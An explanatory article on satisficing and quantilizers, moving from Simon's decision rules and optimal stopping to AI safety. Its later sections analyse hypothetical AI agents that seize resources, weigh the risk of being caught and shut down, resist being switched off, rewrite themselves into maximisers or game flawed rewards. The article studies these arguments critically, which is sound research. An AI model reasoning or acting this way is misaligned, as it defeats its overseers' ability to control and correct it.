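The procedure can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game. He needed to examine fewer than 100 of these sequences in each of two positions he tried, because he was looking for a clearly winning position rather than the best move.

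Satisficing differs from the probability-of-target rule, although both use a level to separate success from failure. Suppose three investments have a 60%, an 80% and a 95% chance of paying at least 1,000. Someone following the target rule compares all three and takes the third. A satisficer who accepts any chance above 75% takes the second if it comes up before the third, without considering the third. Simon's own rule for uncertain outcomes was stricter. It accepts an action only if every possible result is satisfactory, so it rejects all three. The target rule maximises expected utility with a step utility function, so the order of the options doesn't affect the choice, as it does in satisficing.

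### When stopping early is optimal

Economists often treat satisficing as maximising with the cost of search included. Suppose offers for a house are equally likely to be anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000, and waiting for each offer costs 200. If the seller will accept any offer of at least r, holding out for one more offer when r is already on the table gains an average of

(20,000 − r)² / 20,000.

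The seller should wait as long as this gain exceeds 200, and it equals 200 when r is 18,000.

| Lowest acceptable offer | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average cost of waiting | Average left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (take the first) | 1 | 15,000 | 200 | 14,800 |
| 15,000 | 2 | 17,500 | 400 | 17,100 |
| 18,000 | 5 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| 19,000 | 10 | 19,500 | 2,000 | 17,500 |
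| 19,900 | 100 | 19,950 | 20,000 | −50 |

The best policy is to take the first offer of 18,000 or more, which looks exactly like satisficing. The seller's average result is also 18,000. Simon proved in an appendix that, in general, the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected value of refusing and carrying on.

Rules of this kind can be optimal even for someone who knows very little. A person who knows only how many options will come and how each ranks against the earlier ones has the best chance of getting the best option by passing over the first 37% and then taking the first one that beats them all.

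To find the figure of 18,000, the seller has to know the whole distribution of future offers. But Simon expected a real seller to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers came in, without calculating any probabilities.

Finding the optimum also takes time and effort, and Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, argue that these count in judging how good a solution is. In their example, a general can ask one colonel for a brilliant battle plan in three days or another for a riskier plan in three hours. If time is short enough, the general should choose the second colonel despite the riskier plan. To prove that no shorter route exists, a route-finding program must examine routes it will not use. Paradoxically, the time this takes makes the proven route a worse solution than the same route without the proof.

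Nobody who cares about time can guarantee the best overall solution, because calculating how long to spend calculating also takes time. At some point a person has to stop without having shown that it is the right point, though not every stopping point is a good one. Artinger and colleagues conclude that optimisation remains the standard when people know the options and probabilities and can do the calculation, and that satisficing can do better when they can't.

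A good-enough option also isn't always quicker to find than the best one. In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) studied games in which two players take turns to move a token between positions, with a penalty for each move. They found that adapting the usual method for finding the lowest total penalty, so that it only checks whether a player can stay under a limit, saves no time in the worst case. A different method takes time proportional to the number of positions plus the number of moves, while the usual one takes time proportional to their product. With 1,000 positions and 5,000 moves, the sum is 6,000 and the product is 5 million. However, the faster method works only if each penalty is given 1/n of the weight of the one before, where n is a whole number greater than 1.

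### Satisficing among gambles

Brandstätter and colleagues applied the idea to risky choice in their priority heuristic. As *Beyond the Surface* describes it, a person choosing between two gambles asks up to three questions, and stops at the first clear answer:

1. Do the worst payoffs differ by more than 10% of the largest payoff? If so, take the gamble with the better worst payoff.
2. If not, do the probabilities of the worst payoffs differ by more than 0.1? If so, take the gamble whose worst payoff is less likely.
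3. If not, take the gamble with the larger best payoff.

Here the person searches through reasons instead of options, and the aspiration level is the size of difference that counts as decisive. The heuristic predicts both of the popular Allais choices. A 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million have the same worst payoff, with almost the same probability, so the choice depends on the third question, which favours the $5 million. In the other pair, the worst payoffs are $1 million and nothing, which differ by more than 10% of $5 million, so the person takes the certain million.

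These levels depend on the gambles, not on what the person needs. A debtor who must repay 1,000 and uses the heuristic takes a sure 900 over an even chance of 1,000. People also don't always decide on a single reason. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports that they trade off features against each other when a choice is easy, though perhaps through rough comparisons such as "$900 is a lot more than $125" rather than by weighting and adding.

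### Aspirations that keep rising

How a satisficer adjusts its aspiration level matters a great deal in the long run. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, consider a person who repeatedly faces the same slot machines without knowing how they pay. The person scores each machine by adding up u − H over its past plays, where u is the utility of the result and H is the current aspiration level. A machine with a positive total is good enough to play again. If every machine tried so far has a negative total, the person tries a new one.

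Suppose one machine always pays 5 and the other always pays 8. A person who starts with an aspiration level of 4 and happens to try the first machine is satisfied and never tries the second. Someone who never lowers an aspiration level of 100 is satisfied with neither machine and switches between them forever.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's remedy is to be both "realistic" and "ambitious". A realistic person keeps moving the level towards the best average result so far. An ambitious person also raises it above that average from time to time, and does so less and less often but never stops. In the example, the level settles near 5 until the person raises it to 6. The first machine is then no longer good enough, so they try the second, and the level moves towards 8. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person who does both ends up choosing the options with the highest expected utility almost all the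 time, even when payoffs are random and whatever the starting level.

The result holds only for a problem that repeats many times without changing, so it doesn't apply to selling one house. Where it does apply, this satisficer becomes a maximiser. An aspiration level is a lasting limit on an agent only if the level stays fixed.

### A million paperclips

Designers of an artificial agent could fix the level permanently. If they ask for one million paperclips instead of as many as possible, the agent seems to have a reason to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it might carry on regardless. The argument has three premises:

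- The agent chooses whatever gives the highest probability of success.
- That probability never reaches 1, because a sensor may be faulty or the agent may have miscounted.
- More resources, more checking and less human interference all raise it.

If these are true, the agent always has a reason to acquire more, check again and stop people from switching it off, so the limited goal justifies the same steps as an endless one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recounts an example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. A machine with the single goal of proving a mathematical conjecture might turn the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances.

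Suppose a finished batch has a 1% chance of being short, and each check cuts the remaining doubt by 90%.

| Checks | Chance of success | Gain from the latest check, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | – |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 0.0009 |

The gains soon become tiny, but an agent that cares about nothing except success has nothing to weigh against them, so it never stops.

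The premise about certainty is hard to fault for an ideal reasoner. A real computer rounds, and standard double-precision arithmetic stores a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1. But rounding would only make the agent indifferent to further steps, so it would still have no reason to refrain from them.

The premise about resources and interference is true of some steps and false of others, because seizing resources is risky. Suppose the agent already has a 99.99% chance of success. Taking over other factories would raise this to 99.9999%, but there is a 1% chance that people would catch it and shut it down before it finished. The attempt would lower its overall chance to about 99%, so it should leave the factories alone. Trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught were below about 1 in 10,000. In this case the limited goal makes the agent far more cautious than an agent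 that wants as many paperclips as possible. If that agent's own factory could make a billion paperclips and the others a trillion, it should try to take them over even with a 98% chance of failing and ending up with nothing.

That caution may not last once the million paperclips exist. Being shut down then no longer threatens the agent's goal, unless people would also scrap the paperclips, so even a tiny gain in certainty is enough to justify trying for it. An agent powerful enough to face no real opposition would have little reason for caution at any stage. A limited goal can also be very hard to achieve, as with Minsky's conjecture, and extra resources may then add a lot to the chance of success.

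The most doubtful assumption is that the agent cares only about success. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with concerns besides paperclips could likewise turn down a small gain in certainty.

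Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that such a model understands what people mean by a goal, but it is weaker evidence of how a capable agent would act because, as Turner points out, a system may know what its designers wanted and still pursue something else. The limited-goal argument shows that limiting a goal to a fixed number is no substitute for giving the agent other values, but it does not settle what a trained system will value.

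### Costs, deadlines and thresholds

Penalising the agent for effort can make it stop checking. If the penalty for each check equals the value of 0.01 percentage points of success, the agent in the table stops after two checks, because the third would gain only 0.009 percentage points. But the penalty also has to cover harm to the things people care about. If it covers spending on electricity but not damage, the agent has no reason to avoid damage, and it may steal electricity if that is cheaper than buying it.

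A deadline limits how long the agent works towards the goal but not how drastically it acts before then. A deadline can even lead the agent to act more drastically, as it did for the investor who borrowed most heavily when the deadline was close and the goal still far off.

Designers could also set a threshold for the probability of success. With a threshold of 99.9%, the agent would stop after one check. It would be a satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets the threshold. Bostrom's argument assumes that the agent maximises the probability of success, so it no longer applies as it stands.

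### Nothing in the rule favours mild plans

Suppose the agent accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of producing a million paperclips. Buying them from wholesalers has a 99.2% chance, building a factory 99.5%, and taking control of the steel industry 99.99%. All three plans pass, so the rule permits the extreme plan without requiring it. The agent's choice depends on which plan its search finds first, or on how it breaks ties. A search procedure that is good at finding high-scoring plans may well find the steel industry plan first.

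A satisficer may find it acceptable to turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once the expected number of paperclips reaches nine, for example when it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the change will not lower the agent's expected number of paperclips unless others punish it for being a maximiser. If the agent can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may be much simpler than working out a detailed plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous.

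The title is stronger than the argument, which shows only that an agent may accept the change, not that it prefers it. A reader commenting on the post gave an example in which the agent has to change. Sally the Satisficer needs an expected nine paperclips, and a game show offers her a coin toss. She gets eight if she loses, and if she wins she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, and her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can reach her level only by becoming a maximiser.

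Sally could avoid the rewrite if she could decide in advance to refuse the nine and keep to that decision, as a resolute investor does after the coin has landed. But in this game she would then act just like a maximiser.

How the agent treats gambles depends on whether its threshold applies to expected value or to each outcome. Another reader points out that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so Armstrong's agent would accept it as readily as ten paperclips for certain. If the agent counted no more than nine paperclips in any outcome, the same gamble would be worth practically nothing. But an agent with this capped utility function is still a maximiser, and like Bostrom's it could keep recounting its nine paperclips.

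Making the threshold permanent causes a different problem. Armstrong suggests that an agent required never to let its expected utility drop below the threshold could blind itself to new information so that its expectations would never fall. Readers also noted that a satisficer might build a maximising machine to do the job, which would keep maximising after the satisficer had what it needed.

### What "for most goals" means

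These examples show that a satisficer could choose an extreme plan. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, tried to show that it would tend to. They call a decision rule retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the utility function, redirects its choices. Take a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B. Suppose that each utility function that makes the agent likelier to end in A than in B can be matched with n functions that make B likelier, each formed by rearranging its utilities among the outcomes, and that no function is matched twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any utility function, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

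In their main example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Staying alive counts as seeking power in their sense, because it keeps more outcomes within reach. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. In each case, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

| Utility of dying | Number of assignments | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives | Random choice survives |
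|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Average | | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die under two of the six assignments, and equally likely to do either under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that two-thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival for every rule they compare, but for the satisficer the share is one-third.

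All three averages are 67%, and an agent that always picked the worst outcome would have the same average. The figure comes from the number of outcomes, two of which involve staying alive, not from what satisficers or maximisers are trying to do. The theorem covers every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. If all plans start out equally likely, this includes quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-ranked fraction of plans. So aiming lower does not by itself protect an agent from whatever tendency the counting reveals.

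"Most" here means most ways of shuffling a given set of utilities among the outcomes. It does not mean most goals that designers would choose or that training would produce, nor does it tell us how likely any particular agent is to seek power. Thorstad objects to the counting itself, though his main target is an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents. He values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her. If we also listed blackmail, murder and many other crimes against her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

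Thorstad also imagines replacing the single "shut down" outcome with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. Either designers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

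To answer this kind of doubt, Turner and Tadepalli would have to appeal to how people train agents. They argue that a useful training method has to be retargetable, because people want to direct it at many different tasks, and that better methods are more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. A better explorer can learn to go wherever the rewards are. This makes it plausible that capable agents could be steered into seeking power, but Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that it doesn't prove that people will build agents that do. They also say that the results are no cause for concern if the agent's goals match human interests. Staying alive in Pac-Man is also different from taking control from people, and showing that an agent would take control requires a separate argument about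 what it would have to do to keep its options open.

The result for satisficers also depends on choosing at random among acceptable outcomes. Simon's satisficer examines options in order and takes the first acceptable one. If Pac-Man considers dying first and accepts it whenever it is worth at least 3, he dies under four of the six assignments, and the tendency reverses. The theorem does not cover this rule, because the choice depends on the order of the options as well as their utilities. A designer could therefore have an agent consider mild plans first, but would need some way to tell it which plans are mild.

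## Quantilizers: choosing at random among good options

One way to tell an agent which plans are mild is to show it what people ordinarily do. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, built a decision rule on this idea. Taylor called an agent that follows the rule a quantilizer. It picks at random among plans that score well, and plans that are rare in ordinary behaviour have little chance of being picked.

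### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer gives the agent a proxy utility, a measure of success that may leave out things the designer cares about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, has the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The designer also supplies a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person doing the same job would take it. Finally, the designer sets a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then takes three steps:

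1. Rank all the actions by expected proxy utility.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their combined probability under the base distribution is q.
3. Draw one of these actions at random, using their base probabilities divided by q.

If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability above the cut-off counts.

Suppose the goal is a million paperclips, and the base distribution describes what human purchasing managers do when they get such an order. Suppose also that one manager in a million tries to take over the steel industry.

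| Plan | Chance of success | Base distribution (q = 1) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the steel industry | 99.99% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Build a factory | 99.5% | 2% | 20% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Buy from wholesalers | 99.2% | 18% | 79.999% | 0 | 0 |
| Buy from local shops | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the order off | 50% | 29.9999% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
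| Average chance of success | | 79.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.99% |

With q = 0.1, the agent keeps the takeover, the factory and just under half of the wholesalers' 18%. Dividing by 0.1 makes the takeover and the factory each ten times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 1, the agent imitates the managers. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that have some probability under the base distribution.

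An aspiration level specifies how good an outcome must be to count as good enough, whereas a quantilizer's cut-off specifies what share of ordinary behaviour to accept. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer would accept the top tenth of plans in the base distribution even if every plan were hopeless, and reject the other nine-tenths even if every plan were excellent.

A satisficer behaves like a quantilizer if it draws plans from the base distribution until one meets its aspiration level. With a level of 99%, about a fifth of the draws meet the level, so q is 0.2 and the satisficer takes over the steel industry once in 200,000 decisions. With a level of 99.9%, only the takeover meets the level, so the satisficer keeps drawing until it gets that plan. The danger of a level therefore depends on how rarely draws from the base distribution meet it, which the person setting the level may not know. Setting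 q instead fixes that rarity in advance.

### A limit on costs that nobody foresaw

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Actions above the cut-off have Q(a) = D(a)/q, actions below it have Q(a) = 0, and an action that straddles it has something in between. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost that the proxy leaves out, which can be any amount that is not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

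Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. The designer needs to know only that ordinary behaviour has a low hidden cost on average, not what the cost is or which actions carry it.

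The designer can therefore set q according to how much risk is acceptable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, assumes the designer trusts that the proxy's average error under the base distribution is below some amount. If that amount is 0.1 and the designer can tolerate an average error of 5, q should be 0.1/5 = 0.02. The agent's average error reaches 5 only in the worst case, when all the error under the base distribution falls on the actions the agent keeps.

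The limit applies to each decision, and risks accumulate over many of them. Suppose a harmful action has a base probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful action in 10,000 independent decisions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

People behaving ordinarily would have a 1% chance of causing the harm over the same number of decisions. Guaranteeing that the agent's chance is no higher would require q to be almost 1, which leaves the agent hardly any room to do better than people do.

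### Why this rule and not another

Quantilizing is one of many rules that mix imitation with maximisation. Suppose the designer requires the agent's expected hidden cost to be at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, whatever the hidden cost function is. Taylor proved that, among all strategies that meet this condition, a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility.

The proof starts from the condition, which has to hold even if all the cost falls on a single action. No action can therefore be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The best way to choose under this cap is to give the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

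A common alternative is to score each action by its proxy utility minus a penalty for being unusual, and take the action with the highest score. The agent still settles on a single action, so if that action has a huge hidden harm, the agent causes all of it. When there are very many possible actions, this harm can exceed any fixed multiple of the ordinary harm.

The proof does not determine q. If the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour is at most k, in the same units as the proxy, then a quantilizer's true performance is on average at least

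its average proxy utility − k/q.

Suppose the managers' behaviour does hidden harm as bad as losing one percentage point of success. The guarantee is then 78.8 for imitation, 94.2 for q = 0.2, 89.3 for q = 0.1 and −0.5 for q = 0.01. The best setting in the paperclip example is q = 0.2, where the agent keeps all of the wholesalers' probability and none of the shops'. A smaller q adds at most 0.8 points of success, while the possible hidden harm grows without limit as q approaches zero.

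### Hidden benefits

All of this assumes that the proxy leaves out only costs. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) analysed the case where it may leave out benefits too. Carey treated true performance as the proxy plus a hidden reward, positive or negative, and assumed that the hidden reward of the human demonstrations averaged at least −k.

| Possible size of the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
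|---|---|
| Limited benefits, unlimited harms | A quantilizer |
| Unlimited benefits, limited harms | Imitation or maximising the proxy |
| Unlimited benefits and unlimited harms | Imitation |

A small example shows why benefits matter. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good that the proxy misses, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm that it also misses. The average is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks safe. But if the harmful actions score slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only those, and loses 1,000 every time. The good actions were cancelling out the harm, and the agent has discarded them. In general, if no hidden benefit is larger than c, the loss can be as much as

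k/q + c(1 − q)/q,

and if there is no such c, the agent has no guarantee at all.

How serious this is depends on the task. A person's everyday choices can have large, unpredictable effects, both good and bad, far in the future, and a very capable agent might be able to tell which are which. For a narrow job with few side effects, it is more plausible that the proxy mainly leaves out harm. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

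### Early experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. Human players demonstrated the tasks, and the quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the demonstrations and with agents trained to maximise the proxy.

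| Task | Proxy | What the proxy maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
| Play video pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

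The quantilizers did better than the proxy maximisers in all three tasks, but plain imitation did better still in two of them, so the results are little evidence that selecting the best demonstrations helps. Selection had a clear advantage only in the hopping robot task.

The results also did not match the theory. The quantilizers had a guarantee only in pinball, because it was the only task whose hidden reward had an upper limit. Carey suggests that the agents may fall short of the theory because they learn from a sample of behaviour, not the whole base distribution, and copy it imperfectly. Samples of top performances can be very small. The top 1% is about four of the 380 pinball games and 38 of the 3,835 hopping attempts.

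*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had earlier tested a cut-off similar to an aspiration level. The agent explores every state it can reach, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above the cut-off, and stays there. The test used a grid of 25 squares, in which one square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four others were really worth 0.9.

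Choosing at random protects an agent only when good options outnumber those that falsely appear good. With four good squares, a standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false square, so it observed a reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.01. The randomising agents observed about as much reward, and their true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77. With one good square, their true reward was only 0.05 to 0.38, depending on the level. Even choosing between the good square and the false one with equal probability would have averaged only 0.45.

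Everitt and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which a learning agent circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up a fifth of the maximum score could have chosen from many ways to win. In that game, a minimum score is easier to set than a top share of actions, because it can be set without estimating how common circling is among human players.

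### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer's safety depends on having a base distribution that is safe on average, and *Embedded Agency* lists where to get one as an unsolved problem. Records of human behaviour are the obvious source, but finding out whether managers attempt a takeover once in a million orders or once in a billion would require watching a great many managers. A designer would more likely train a model to predict what people do, and such models are least reliable about very rare actions. The limit on risk holds relative to the model's distribution rather than people's real behaviour. If the model put the chance of a takeover at one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could attempt one as often as once in every hundred decisions, however rarely real managers do.

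Treating all possible plans as equally likely avoids the need for data but gives up most of the safety. The takeover is then considered as likely as any other plan, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about rules that tend to keep options open applies to the agent. The result also depends on how one counts plans. If a false source of reward can be reached by a thousand routes and a genuine one by ten, most of the high-scoring plans lead to the false one. Everitt and colleagues had to require that the agent's candidate plans each draw their reward from different states, and they call the resulting procedure unsuitable for practical use.

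Choosing q also carries risk. *Embedded Agency* compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. For the paperclip agent, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point and makes a takeover ten times as likely, though the chance is still only one in 10,000. Lowering q to one in a million raises the average chance of success by another half a point but makes a takeover certain. A company that watched the agent improve at each setting would see no warning before the last one.

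No choice of the quantilizer's cutoff helps if the proxy is bad enough. When actions can score highly only by doing harm, the top-scoring tenth of ordinary behaviour is also the most harmful tenth.

### Many decisions in a row

Rare harms add up over 10,000 decisions even when each decision is separate, but the problem is worse when a combination of decisions causes the harm. Suppose an agent twice names a number between 0 and 1, higher numbers score more, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. An agent with q = 1/8 that treats the two choices separately always names two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64, so if this combination is harmful, the agent makes the harm 64 times as likely, rather than eight. With n decisions, the factor can be as high as (1/q)ⁿ.

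Suppose an agent buys or sells one share every minute, with q = 0.5 and a base distribution that makes buying and selling equally likely. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. The agent could spell out any program of that length without ever making a trade more than twice as likely as usual. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that a series of actions can depart far from the base distribution even when each action is limited.

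The agent could instead rank whole sequences of decisions and draw from the top fraction of those. In the two-number game, it would accept any pair that adds up to at least 1.5, and no pair could be more than eight times as likely as before. But this spreads one small improvement over the entire sequence. If scores vary normally and independently, choosing each of 10,000 decisions from its own top 1% improves the average decision by 2.7 standard deviations, while choosing the whole sequence from the top 1% of sequences improves it by only 0.027.

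Between these extremes, one can assume that hidden costs add up from one decision to the next. Quantilizing each decision separately then keeps the expected total within 1/q times the ordinary total. Vanessa Kosoy extended this to problems in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. In this version, called quantilal control, the hidden cost is an unknown penalty attached to individual steps. The agent can then choose each action by looking only at its current situation, and if it discounts future rewards at a constant rate, it never needs to change its policy. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

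Quantilizing over time is therefore not fundamentally harder to compute than maximising. But the assumption about costs rules out the share-trading example by definition. Anyone who adopts this assumption has to argue separately that the agent's steps cannot do much more harm together than the sum of the harm each does alone.

### Passing the job to a maximiser

A satisficer may meet its target by building a maximiser to do its work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to do this, because building a maximiser may score highly but is very unlikely under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the agent would do it at most 100 times as often as people do.

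*Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep its own limits when it improves itself or builds other agents. Delegation can be unlikely in any one decision even though nothing in the agent's goals counts against it, but it needs to happen only once, since the successor may have no limits at all. Delegation may not be so unusual either. Programmers with a hard scheduling problem often write a program to find the best schedule, so a base distribution taken from programmers would often include delegating to maximisers. Most of those programs are harmless because they can only produce schedules, but the same habit could be dangerous in an agent able to build much more general systems.

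### Short plans

Another criticism is that quantilizing amounts to maximising with a limit on the length of the plan. Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs, with shorter ones more likely. A program of n bits then has a probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores at least about as well as the best program of that length. Conversely, the first 2ⁿ or so programs in a fixed random list probably include one in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and a maximiser can specify its position with about n bits. On this view, q = 0.01 is like letting a maximiser write about seven bits, and people who distrust a maximiser limited to short outputs should also distrust a quantilizer.

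The comparison is accurate only up to a constant number of bits, which is a problem when n is small. If the constant is 100 bits, q can be off by a factor of about 10³⁰, which makes the equivalence useless for an agent with q = 0.01. The comparison also covers only how well the two agents score, and they can differ in how much harm they do. A maximiser restricted to short plans always takes the best one, even if it is catastrophic. A quantilizer chooses that plan with at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution, and if that distribution comes from people's behaviour, a short program for causing a catastrophe can still be very improbable.

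### The best of N answers

AI developers also often pick the best item from a random list. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to the same question, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model supplies the base distribution and the reward model supplies the proxy utility.

The quantilizer's limit also applies here, with N in place of 1/q. An answer can be selected only if it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N times its probability under the language model. So no answer becomes more than N times as likely, and the expected value of any hidden cost grows by at most a factor of N. More generally, if an agent draws m samples, keeps the k best and picks one of them at random, the limit is m/k. Drawing 1,000 samples and picking at random from the best ten approximates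 a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Choosing the best of 100 samples has the same cap as that quantilizer, but the result falls below the top 1% of answers in 37% of cases, while the quantilizer always chooses from the top 1%. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem that no strategy with the same cap can have a higher average score than the quantilizer.

Best-of-N sampling can therefore show what happens as people loosen the limit. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested it with several language models on a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, the scores from the reward model kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. They proved that best-of-N sampling can always go wrong in this way once N passes some critical size. They also designed a method that penalises answers for being much more likely than they were under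 the original model, and proved that its performance does not decline as it draws more samples.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N sampling. They measure success by how often the chosen answer beats a typical answer from the same model, since people usually judge answers by comparing them. On this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does as well as any method can. Too large an N still causes problems, and they too propose a penalty that removes them.

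Whether the decline happens in practice depends on the answers with the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Whether or Where?* that quality can fall as N grows only if, somewhere on the reward model's ranking, higher-ranked answers are worse than lower-ranked ones. This never happens if the reward model's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed. If extreme errors are common enough, an extremely high score is probably due to an error, and the chosen answer's quality eventually falls back to the language model's average. It can fall below that average if the reward model's largest errors are on bad answers.

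Gui and colleagues then examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, using public data from 2024 with 32 answers to each question. In only six combinations were the answers in the top eighth worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, correctness peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. Three others made the results worse from the start, by 8 to 17 points. In most combinations, drawing up to 32 samples did no visible harm. Nobody can tell from these data what would happen at N = 1,000, because a flaw in the top 0.1% of answers hardly shows until N is about that large.

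### What the limit costs

Few leading AI companies defend limits on optimisation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that neither satisficers nor quantilizers will be worthwhile, because they restrict an agent's planning in every task, even safe ones. It describes a more promising approach, in which agents are trained only on the short-term results of their actions and a human or other trusted overseer approves their plans. This judgement is a forecast, since the report also says that most methods of this kind are untested on the most advanced systems.

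The results on best-of-N sampling partly support it. A low cap on N would have helped with the six problem cases and held back many of the others, but the cap can be set separately for each combination. Gui and colleagues used half of the data for each combination to decide whether to lower N, and the other half to check the effect. Correctness rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six problem cases and by 0.85 points overall. Choosing the caps required answers already marked right or wrong, which are hard to get for the open-ended jobs where hidden harm is most worrying.

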